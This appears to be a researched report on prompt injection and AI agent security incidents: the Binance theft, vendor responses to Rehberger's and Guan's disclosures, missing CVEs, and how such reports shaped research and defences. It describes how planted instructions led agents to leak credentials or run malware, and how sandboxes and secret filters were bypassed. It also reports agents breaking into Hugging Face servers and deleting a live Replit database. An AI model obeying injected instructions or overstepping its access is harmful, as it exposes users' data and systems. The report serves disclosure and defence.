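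Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials, and says that "none of it required a model". Investigators at Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency, also found no evidence that AI agents made decisions as the thieves moved the money, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

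Segal has the better case on the published facts, since fake interviews and malware long predate language models. But the attackers could still have used a chatbot where they didn't need one, for example to write the recruiter's messages, and Binance might have no way of knowing.

It is also unclear how the attackers used Binance's tool. They might have planted instructions for it to read, which would make this a prompt injection. But they already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have typed requests into a tool he was allowed to use. Either would be misuse of an AI tool with too much access, but only a prompt injection would confirm the risk that most red-teaming reports warn about.

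It is also unclear whether the theft would have failed without the tool. If the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems another way, the tool may only have saved them time; otherwise, they could not have stolen any of the $6.3 billion without it. Any total for 2026 losses from AI agents will depend mostly on how this case is classified.

An agent can also cause harm without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) describe the incident in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*

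### Why confirmed losses are few

Confirmed losses from prompt injection are hard to find. EchoLeak had no known victim, and the company in the $5 million procurement fraud is unnamed. There may have been few successful attacks, or many that nobody detected or disclosed.

The number of confirmed losses is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that somebody notices, traces to the agent and makes public. In a hypothetical case, 200 attempts with a 5% success rate and a 30% chance of confirmation would produce three confirmed losses. If there were 20,000 attempts with the same success rate but a 0.3% chance of confirmation, there would still be three confirmed losses, but 100 times as many victims.

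The chance that an attack will be confirmed is probably low. A hijacked agent uses permissions that it is supposed to have, so its log may show only routine actions, such as reading a file and sending a message. The attacker's instruction may be invisible to the person who checks. If the agent leaks a credential and the thief uses it a month later, investigators may record a stolen password and never find out how it was leaked.

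People may also keep quiet about incidents. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview infected his company laptop has to admit he was using it to look for another job before anyone can investigate. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but he expects disclosure to be late and incomplete wherever employees fear punishment. Someone who had switched off an agent's approval prompts against company policy would have a similar reason to say nothing.

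Binance could hardly have kept its loss secret, because cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers and customers noticed when it suspended withdrawals. If a company's agent forwarded a few hundred confidential emails, the leak would leave no such public trace, and the company itself might not know about it.

There are also fairly strong reasons to think attacks are rare, at least for now. Criminals have little reason to experiment with prompt injection while older methods still work. The Binance attackers carried out most of their attack with a tampered download and a fake employer. Prompt injection is also unreliable, particularly against stronger models, and an attacker often can't see what the agent did with the message.

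The shortage of confirmed losses from hidden text on GitHub is about what one would expect from the number of attempts, so there is no need to assume that victims are hiding losses. Even if all 43 attacks had reached an agent running Luna, the replay suggests only about eight hijackings in just over a year. Some of those would have done nothing worse than mislabel an issue.

The same reasoning doesn't work for email or internal company documents, because nobody has counted the attempts there. The lack of confirmed losses is weak evidence of safety in these settings, where a successful attack could also expose the most.

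Companies could gather better evidence without waiting for victims to notice an attack. An established technique is to leave a fake credential where only the agent should be able to read it, and to raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. The alarm would reveal a theft even if the agent's log looked normal. If a vendor did this for thousands of customers and published the number of decoys and alarms, outsiders could calculate the rate of successful thefts per decoy. This method would still miss attackers who wanted something other than credentials.

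## What vendors changed after reports

Outsiders can rarely count successful attacks on an agent, but they can often see what the vendor did after somebody reported a flaw. Responses range from a repair within days to no answer at all:

- A code fix changes the harness. Sourcegraph, which makes the coding agent Amp, stopped one attack apparently just by cleaning invisible characters out of the text Amp reads, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*.
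- Model training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions.
- A safer default removes a permission that every user had from the start. After Johann Rehberger showed that four commands could leak data from Claude Code, Anthropic took them off the list that the agent could run without asking, according to a summary on daily.dev.
- Changed documentation warns users about a risk but leaves the product as it was.
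- A new bounty scope invites reports that the vendor used to turn away, as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty did.
- A refusal closes the report because the vendor considers the behaviour expected, already known or outside its rules.
- Silence leaves the researcher without an answer, sometimes after an initial acknowledgment.

A code fix or a safer default protects everyone who installs it, while a warning protects only those who read it and act on it. Better training can help every product built on the model, but it only makes attacks less likely to work. Outsiders can rarely trace an improvement to one report, because a new model differs from the old one in so many ways.

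Vendors may also disagree about who should fix a flaw. Rehberger told all the major model companies that their models followed instructions written in invisible characters, in most cases more than 16 months before his August 2025 post on Amp. Only OpenAI seemed to have addressed this in its model or the interface to it. Sourcegraph therefore had to clean Amp's input itself, as did every other company whose agent ran on an affected model.

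### When a report deserves the credit

A vendor may fix a flaw after a report for reasons unrelated to the report. The evidence that the report led to the fix is strong if the vendor credits the reporter, the change matches the flaw described, and nothing suggests that the vendor was already working on it.

The evidence that a report led to a fix is about as good for Cursor's response to Rehberger as for any other case. Cursor's code editor could draw diagrams containing images from outside servers, so an injected instruction could leak a stolen password by putting it in an image's address. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025, Cursor resolved it on 7 July, and customers could install the fix from 29 July. The flaw also got a CVE that officially credits Rehberger. There is no sign that Cursor was already working on the flaw before his report,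 though it could have been.

Rehberger's post on Anthropic's file server does not show that his report led to the fix, because Elad Beber had reported the same flaw. The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) thanks Beber, so Anthropic would presumably have fixed the flaw without Rehberger's report.

Anthropic and Aonan Guan, the researcher who hijacked three companies' agents on GitHub, disagree about when Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox. The sandbox is supposed to let the agent contact only approved sites, but Guan found that a malformed address could pass the check and then lead to an unapproved one. He reported this on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company says its own security team had already found the flaw, put the fix in public code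 on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March in version 2.1.88. Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90, around the time of his report.

Anthropic's account is stronger because anyone can look up the date of a public code change. A tester could settle the rest by trying the attack on version 2.1.88. But Guan also complained that Anthropic had issued no CVE and hadn't mentioned the flaw in its release notes, and that complaint still applies no matter who found the flaw first.

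### How vendors answered the Month of AI Bugs

This table covers ten of the 29 posts in Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, which together involve six products from five vendors. It shows what the vendor had changed by the time he published each post in August 2025.

| Post | Product (vendor) | Date of report | Response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | October 2024 | No answer about a fix | None mentioned |
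| 2 | Codex (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | Refused the same day | None mentioned |
| 4 | Cursor (Cursor) | 30 June 2025 | Fixed | Yes |
| 5 | Amp (Sourcegraph) | Found in early July 2025 | Fixed within days | None mentioned |
| 6, 7, 8 | Devin (Cognition) | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer | None mentioned |
| 16, 17 | Amp (Sourcegraph) | 14 June 2025 | Fixed | None mentioned |
| 26 | Kiro (AWS) | 15 July 2025 | Fixed by 5 August | No |

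Rehberger had privately reported the flaws described in all ten posts. Vendors fixed five, refused to fix one and did not respond to his reports of the other four. Only one flaw had a CVE.

Other records show that vendors fixed the flaws described in four more posts. Anthropic fixed the file server and Claude Code's list of commands. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that AWS patched a flaw in its Amazon Q agent and that Microsoft patched one with the same impact in GitHub Copilot. All of these flaws except the one in Amazon Q have CVEs. That brings the total to nine fixes and four CVEs across the 14 posts.

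Nine in 14 is probably too high an estimate of the share of flaws fixed across the whole series. Fixed flaws are easier to trace because a fix tends to result in an advisory or a news summary, and the four extra posts all described fixed flaws. Willison, who read the first 15 posts as they appeared, was more struck by how many flaws remained unfixed.

The ten posts cover only five vendors, so they don't reflect ten independent decisions. Three of the five responded well. Sourcegraph, Cursor and AWS fixed everything that Rehberger reported to them in this group, while he could not confirm any fix from OpenAI or Cognition. His three posts about Devin share a report date and the same lack of response from Cognition, so counting them separately makes vendors as a whole look less responsive.

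#### What silence can hide

Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report on Devin within days but didn't answer his questions about a fix or a joint disclosure. After more than 120 days, he published *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red. He showed that instructions on a website could make Devin download and run malware. The next two posts covered leaked secrets and a built-in tool that could open Devin's machine to the internet.

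Devin had at least one working defence. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes a failed attempt to leak data through Slack's automatic link previews, which Cognition had apparently turned off for Devin's messages. Rehberger did this research in April and published it in August, so Cognition could have fixed some of the flaws in between without telling him. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* recommends a separate approval step, outside the chat, for sensitive actions such as opening a port. Cognition never told Rehberger whether it planned to add one.

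It is also unclear how OpenAI responded to Rehberger's October 2024 report of ways around a ChatGPT feature that decides which web addresses are safe to load. Some still worked when he prepared Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, and by then an attacker could also use them to steal past conversations. Shortly before publication, he noticed that OpenAI had stopped exposing the feature in the part of ChatGPT that runs on the user's side. This may have been part of a fix, but he couldn't tell because OpenAI hadn't answered his messages.

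#### Private reports and public pressure

One aim of the series, according to Embrace the Red, was to encourage "accountability and timely action" from unresponsive vendors. But the five fixes in the table all came before Rehberger published the corresponding posts. Private reports seem to have been enough to prompt these fixes, although a vendor that knows a researcher will publish has a reason to hurry.

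Publishing a report probably matters more when the vendor has already rejected it. Anthropic reportedly closed one of Rehberger's later reports as out of scope, then accepted it as a security flaw only after public discussion. The posts about Devin don't show whether publication had a similar effect on Cognition, because they cover only what the company had done before the posts were published.

### Aonan Guan's three reports

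ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's post of 15 April 2026 about his attacks on Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The post gives more detail about the vendors' replies than the press coverage does, though the replies are as Guan quotes them.

Guan started with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws. He put instructions in the title of a proposed change, and the agent posted the project's keys in a public comment, presenting them as a security finding. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

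| Vendor | Payment | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report and credited five researchers |
| GitHub | $500 | Refused, then reopened the report and described further restrictions as under study |

Guan gives the amount of Google's payment, which The Next Web called undisclosed. He should know the amount because he is one of the five people credited. None of the companies issued a CVE or an advisory.

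#### Anthropic's narrow fix

After Guan's report in October 2025, Anthropic told him the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic then blocked the command he had used to read the credentials.

The fix came after the report and matches Guan's demonstration exactly, which is good evidence that the report caused the change. The close match also makes the fix weak, because Guan points out that another common command can read the same information. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use and forbidding all others, since a list of forbidden commands will always miss some. An agent that reviews code only by reading it, for example, may not need to run commands at all.

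#### GitHub's change of mind

GitHub first closed Guan's report on Copilot as informative, calling the flaw a known issue without significant security risk. It also said it couldn't reproduce the attack, which doesn't fit well with calling the flaw known and suggests that its staff hadn't seen exactly what Guan was describing.

Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's own software. GitHub had built three barriers against credential theft. The first removed secrets from the information the agent's commands could see, the second scanned the agent's changes for secrets, and the third was a firewall that limited the sites the agent could contact. Guan had got past all three. The first, for example, did not cover other programs running beside the agent's commands, and the commands could read the secrets from those programs.

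This persuaded GitHub to reopen the report, and it paid Guan in March 2026. Its final reply called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and thanked him for having "sparked some great internal discussions". By GitHub's account, the company already knew about the weakness and was looking for ways to restrict access further, so Guan's report may have raised the priority of any later fix but didn't start the work.

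Google paid and credited the reporter, but there is no description of a fix to compare with the report. The payment confirms that Google took the flaw seriously, but it doesn't show how customers benefited, if they did.

### When a vendor calls the behaviour expected

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report on Codex as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers and had no internet access by default. Users could allow full access, write their own list of approved sites, or choose "Common Dependencies", a preset list of 71 domains intended for downloading software components.

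One of the 71 domains was azure.com, where anyone can rent a server. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how Rehberger rented a server there, planted instructions in a GitHub issue and took remote control of the machine Codex was using.

When Rehberger published, OpenAI hadn't acted on the feedback about the short list of allowed sites it had written. Its documentation had asked for feedback on the list, and removing or narrowing one entry would have been a modest change. OpenAI could reasonably point out that it had turned internet access off by default and that Rehberger himself called the warning in its documentation "pretty clear". But someone who chooses the short list over full access is trying to be careful, and probably assumes that the list keeps strangers' servers out.

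Anthropic gave a similar answer about Computer Use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer through its screen. Rehberger made a web page with instructions to download a file and launch it, and the agent followed them. According to the slides for *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Anthropic closed the report as informative because its disclaimer already covered the risk. The feature had done roughly what Anthropic had warned it might do.

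A fairer way to judge these refusals is by whether the behaviour matched what the vendor had led users to expect. By that standard, Anthropic's refusal over Computer Use is the easiest to defend. OpenAI's is weaker because the approved list implied some protection. GitHub's first refusal is the weakest because GitHub had built three barriers to stop what Guan did.

Vendors can also later change what they treat as a security flaw. In April 2026 PromptArmor reported that a malicious email could make a version of Codex leak the contents of other emails, and OpenAI fixed it. OpenAI had opened its Safety Bug Bounty a month earlier, and the new scope may have led to the fix. But OpenAI might have fixed the leak under the old rules too, because a leak of private mail is easier to recognise as a security flaw than an overly broad list of allowed domains.

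### Missing CVEs

Whether a flaw in an agent gets a CVE identifier depends heavily on the vendor. Rehberger's attacks on GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q both let a stranger run commands on a developer's machine. The Copilot flaw has a CVE, but AWS issued none for the one in Amazon Q, although the tool had been downloaded more than a million times. AWS also issued none for the flaws in Kiro, which Rehberger considered at least high severity. On a plain reading of the CVE rules, a flaw should easily qualify if it lets a stranger run commands and the vendor has confirmed it by patching it.

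*BadVibes* (2026), a slide deck from a Black Hat security conference in Asia, lists 26 reported flaws in 16 coding agents. All were command injections, which make an agent's software run a command it should have blocked. Seven had CVEs, but five of those were reserved and not yet public, so customers could look up only two of the 26, both in Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the 12 flaws in products from OpenAI, Google, AWS, Cursor, Microsoft and GitHub had a CVE.

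A vendor may have rejected some of these reports or still been deciding, so the 19 missing identifiers aren't necessarily all failures. Cursor and Microsoft have both had CVEs for flaws Rehberger reported, which suggests even a single company isn't consistent about CVEs.

The flaws themselves are harder to excuse. For example, the command checker in Google's Gemini CLI recognised a harmless command but missed a second one hidden behind it. This is an ordinary programming error in the harness, and a company can repair and catalogue it like any other.

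A CVE can also be issued for a component that customers don't recognise. Claude Code's sandbox had an earlier, worse flaw than the one Guan and Anthropic disputed. A setting meant to block all outside traffic instead allowed all of it. The CVE for that flaw was issued for a software library called sandbox-runtime, not for Claude Code. SecurityWeek quotes Guan's objection that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists.

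Missing CVEs also make it harder to show that reports lead to fixes. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and who found the flaw. The Kiro flaw has no such record, so the evidence that Rehberger's report led to the fix is mainly the dates in his own post.

### Flaws that came back

Rehberger found that Kiro, like Amp and GitHub Copilot, could change its own settings without approval, including the list of outside tools it connected to. AWS fixed this in Kiro 0.1.42, three weeks after his report.

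In July 2026, Fishbein (2026) and a colleague at another security company described an attack on Kiro in which a web page caused the agent to rewrite its list of outside tools and run an attacker's code. Rehberger had already achieved the same result using that list. AWS's original fix may have blocked only some ways of changing the list, or a later version may have opened a new one.

Rehberger's advice to AWS included moving sensitive settings out of the project folder and into the user's private profile. That wouldn't have been enough by itself. Amp already kept its settings in the user's profile, but Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* shows the same kind of takeover, because Amp could also write outside the project folder. His other recommendation, to ask the developer before writing any file, would be safer, but it would constantly interrupt people using a tool whose main job is to write files.

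Cursor also had a second leak through diagrams. It fixed the first in version 1.3, released in July 2025. In October, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) recorded a nearly identical leak through images in diagrams, affecting versions 1.6 and below. A customer who had stopped updating at 1.3 would have been exposed. But because Cursor's flaws had CVEs, a security scanner could at least have warned that customer to update again.

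Other vendors repeat mistakes that a competitor has already fixed. In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, Rehberger reused a web page he had built for an earlier demonstration, and it worked on Amp without changes. Microsoft had fixed a similar leak in GitHub Copilot the year before. A report can therefore get one product completely fixed while having very little effect on another vendor's product.

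### Customers on old versions

Some customers pin a version, so their software keeps using it until somebody changes it. Careful teams often do this so that a faulty or tampered update can't reach them unnoticed. These customers depend on public notices more than anyone else, so a good test of any reason for not publishing a notice is whether it holds for them.

A vendor can update a hosted product for everyone at once, so customers generally don't need a notice to get the fix. They may still want one to know which months of their logs to check. Microsoft issued a CVE for EchoLeak, and The Hacker News reports another for a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Researchers reported those flaws in December 2025 and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026, so users were exposed for about eight months after Microsoft knew.

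The argument doesn't work for agents that customers install or run from their own workflow files. A project that had pinned Anthropic's review agent before the company blocked Guan's command would keep using the vulnerable version. Without a CVE to alert them, its maintainers would have no particular reason to reread the documentation they followed when setting up the agent.

Vendors can also correctly say that no patch will remove prompt injection. A CVE for every prompt that works would send customers many notices they could do nothing about. GitHub's scan for secrets arguably falls under the CVE rules' exclusion for imperfect detection methods, because Guan defeated it by encoding the secrets. But the gap in the barrier that removed secrets is a definite fault in particular versions, and GitHub could describe it in an advisory without promising to solve prompt injection. A customer on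 a pinned version needs that warning even more if no complete fix is coming, because restricting who can trigger the agent may be the only protection.

The argument that users choose their own permissions is fair when the choice is clear and the product enforces it. Someone who gives Codex full internet access after reading OpenAI's warning has accepted a risk, but a Kiro user whose agent rewrote its own settings hadn't chosen the new ones.

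From 20 October to 26 November 2025, Claude Code's sandbox allowed outside traffic for users who had chosen the safest setting, which was supposed to block all of it. Updating fixed the problem, but the update didn't notify them that they had been affected. Anyone who had relied on that setting to protect credentials would have needed to know the dates to decide whether to replace those credentials.

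## How reports shaped research

Academic researchers read many of the same blogs as vendors, and their responses are easier to trace because papers list their sources. An informal report can give researchers a name for a problem, evidence that a laboratory threat also affects products, material for a study, or an idea for a defence. It may also draw them towards flaws that are easy to demonstrate.

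### Naming prompt injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He argued that this was a security flaw because developers were already building software by pasting users' text into prompts.

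Within four days, the technology site Hackaday (2022) had repeated the name "prompt injection" and the comparison with SQL injection. The public AI Incident Database also recorded the original post as *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), under an incident in which people hijacked a company's Twitter bot. Four years later, OpenAI cited the post in its GPT-Red paper when defining prompt injection.

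Willison gave the flaw a name that other people could search for and an analogy that implied a remedy. He hoped model companies would let developers send instructions and data separately, as parameterised queries do for databases. He didn't discover the flaw himself; he credited Goodside's examples, and his post links to an academic paper that already covered the issue. Research on it would probably have gone ahead anyway.

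That hope had faded four days later, when Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post calling the separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. But the name still suggests a comparison with SQL injection, which is presumably why David C explained in December 2025 that prompt injection is not SQL injection.

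### From the laboratory to products

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition in simulated scenarios, mostly without the vendors' additional guardrails, so the competition alone couldn't show that finished products were vulnerable. As evidence that they were, their March 2026 paper cites four of Johann Rehberger's posts and two works by other researchers, and describes indirect injections as "vastly validated in production".

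The posts are good evidence that such attacks have worked on real products, but they can't establish the frequency that "vastly" suggests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further and cites two pages from Rehberger's blog as "real-world incidents", which could easily make readers think the attacks had victims.

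*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent failures and counted harm as real only if somebody had suffered it. Its main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of those involved real harm. The largest single source, Rehberger's blog, accounts for 75 records, none of which had a documented victim.

### Search terms and test cases

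Informal reports can also become part of a study's method. Khodayari and colleagues wrote that they measured injections on the web because the existing evidence was anecdotal. They took their search phrases from 18 research works and 11 blog articles, industry reports and public demonstrations. They then expanded these to 3,963 phrases by swapping in other verbs and nouns.

The researchers then reviewed the matches and rejected about half. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover injections that the search phrases had missed. Of the injections they found, 99% directly told the model to abandon its task. The search relied largely on phrases about ignoring earlier instructions, so it would tend to produce that result whatever other injections were on the web. Site owners may also have copied their wording from the same public demonstrations, in which case the figure partly reflects how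 well known that wording has become.

#### How AgentXploit-Bench chose its cases

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from public reports. AgentXploit-Bench tests whether an auditor with access to an agent's source code can find a known flaw and confirm it. The researchers gathered candidates from CVEs and public security issues dated 2023 to 2025, narrowed the list with help from a language model, and checked every remaining case by hand against the vulnerable code.

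They kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- The flaw allowed a concrete harm, such as stealing data or running a command.
- The vulnerable version could run without proprietary infrastructure.
- A program could check whether the attack had succeeded.

That left 72 cases in 12 open-source projects. The conditions are sensible for a test that others need to repeat, but they exclude much of what informal reports describe. EchoLeak couldn't qualify because nobody outside Microsoft can run the old version of Copilot. An attack that persuades an AI reviewer to overlook a bug would be hard to include because a simple program may not be enough to judge whether it succeeded. Flaws that vendors fixed without telling anyone never reached the list of candidates.

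The benchmark also draws unevenly on different projects because some received more attention in the public record than others. One project, GPT_Academic, supplied 22 of the 72 cases, while OpenHands and RAGFlow supplied one each. In the first run, the researchers' own auditing system succeeded on 86% of the GPT_Academic cases and 48% of the rest. They report both figures, so readers can see how much one project affects the overall score.

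Only 13 of the 72 real agent vulnerabilities involve indirect prompt injection, in which the attack enters through outside content, such as a document the agent retrieves.

#### Turning news into experiments

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) treated reports as hypotheses to test. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to build an offline copy of a reported incident and a matched control that lacks only the cause blamed in the report. In the copy of the Replit deletion, software tests share a database with the live site, while the control's tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the simulated live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

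The researchers first compared each report with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 of 253 records, and two contradicted their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster attributed the deletion to human error after an investigation.

Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications, but the five current models accounted for only 57 of the 108, or 53%, in the main runs. Another 23 worked with older or weaker models, and 16 worked after changes such as allowing more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The method also can't prove what happened at Replit, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs. It does show that the reported cause is enough to produce the harm in the agents they tested, which is far more than a news story can show.

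### Defences that began as blog posts

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to design an agent so that injected text can't trigger a harmful action. They say Willison proposed one of these, the dual LLM pattern, in a 2023 blog post.

The pattern divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the agent has to find an address in a document and send a message to it, the quarantined model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model then gives the label as the message's recipient, and the software fills in the address without showing it to the privileged model.

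Beurer-Kellner's team uses Willison's dual LLM pattern in five of ten case studies. Of the team's six designs, it describes another as a special case of Willison's and a third as his idea taken to its limit. Researchers are still working on the pattern's weaknesses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an example in which an injection can't add a tool call but can make the quarantined model copy notes into a reply, which the agent then sends. The paper also examines a version that tags each value as trusted or untrusted, so that a monitor can check the tags.

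Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits practitioners just as openly. It describes itself as "inspired by" a policy for the Chromium browser and Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

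- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a file. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes because his own version covered only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked an agent as safe if it read untrusted text and could change state but had no access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

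### Citation and influence

A citation shows that researchers knew about a post, but they may have found it after finishing the work. OpenAI could replace the GPT-Red paper's citation of Willison's post with another source for the definition and change nothing else. Removing the blog-derived phrases from the web study, however, might change its results. Khodayari's team could measure this by repeating the search without those phrases and counting the injections it missed.

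Citation counts can also understate influence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, credits Willison with coining "lethal trifecta", but *ASTELD* attributes the term to a Microsoft security analysis. A count of citations to Willison would miss *ASTELD*, even though it uses his idea to explain what is wrong with OpenClaw.

Resemblance is also weak evidence of influence, because people often reach the same idea separately. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) identifies four papers from April to July 2026 that implemented the same defence, scanning a tool's output before the model reads it. It describes the papers as independent, and they did not share a name for the method. A fifth team with a similar defence might have borrowed it from a blog or thought of it themselves.

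Researchers also adopted Willison's vocabulary more readily than his advice. In September 2022, he argued that using more AI to detect injections wasn't a good enough strategy. By 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues listed AI-based detectors among the existing defences, although they shared his doubts.

Better evidence of influence would be an explicit credit for a specific idea, as in Meta's post, or a part of the method that researchers would not have included without the report. Comparing similar flaws would help show influence on a whole field. If the number of papers on one flaw rose sharply after a prominent disclosure, while the number on an equally serious but unpublicised flaw did not, the disclosure probably contributed to the rise. None of these papers includes that comparison.

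### Does research crowd around easy demonstrations?

Prompt injection is easy to demonstrate. A researcher can hide a line of text, film the agent obeying it and publish the video the same day. Academics may then cite the demonstration and build a benchmark around it to test defences. Failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, are harder to turn into a simple experiment.

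Wang and colleagues provide the strongest support for the worry that research is crowding around such attacks. Their 199 eligible incidents include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products and 72 cases of harm in real use:

| | Demonstrated attacks | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 89 | 72 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
| No attacker | 1 | 62 |

Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the Agent Incident Registry with the InjecAgent benchmark. They recorded 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm, but every InjecAgent case involves an attacker. The InjecAgent cases also cover only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces.

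These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. People notice a deleted database at once but may never learn that their mailbox leaked, so two prompt injections in 72 is probably an undercount. Researchers who chose their topics in 2025 were also following most of the public evidence they had, since 50 of that year's 63 eligible incidents in Wang's collection involved an attacker. Incidents without an attacker then rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

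Informal reports also probably did not cause the imbalance. Researchers following the blogs would have concentrated on coding agents, as Rehberger did in August 2025, but *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* found that only 3.5% of the literature it reviewed covered agents that execute code. About 66% covered the perception layer, where an agent takes in information, and under 5% covered the action layer. Rehberger had also demonstrated attacks that persist in an agent's memory, but benchmarks seldom test for these, according to Shahriar's survey.

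Ease of simulation explains this pattern better. Planting text in one tool response takes a single session, and a short program can often check the result. Testing a group of agents over several weeks is much more work. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* also found that attack studies with public code or data mostly used single agents and gave less attention to long-running threats. But it found a concentration of work on memory attacks, which Shahriar's count of benchmarks did not, so the size of any gap depends on which papers a reviewer includes.

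Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to replication. Wang's team built 108 replications for an average of $3.28 each, and 48 of them involved no attacker. Some researchers have also started with users' reports. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* draws on Reddit discussions and GitHub issues about OpenClaw to find misconfigurations and other failures that controlled tests often leave out.

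The replications give researchers reason to keep studying attacks alongside accidents. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 20% to 31% of runs without an attacker and in 0% to 28% of runs with injected instructions. The highest rates, 49% to 73%, came from attacks that used malicious or altered tools and packages. A programme that tested only injected text would miss both accidents and attacks through tools and packages.

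Because of this crowding, a defence may not address the failure a customer has. A filter for injected instructions, for example, has nothing to detect when an agent confuses two databases. Wang and colleagues found that a warning naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool output reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. The researchers knew the hazard in advance, but customers often learn of it only after an accident.

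A good defence against injection can still fail to prevent accidents. Replit's agent could access and change a sensitive system, but nobody has reported that untrusted text played a part in the deletion. The agent could therefore have satisfied Meta's Rule of Two and still deleted the database. Meta acknowledges that following the rule isn't enough to protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.
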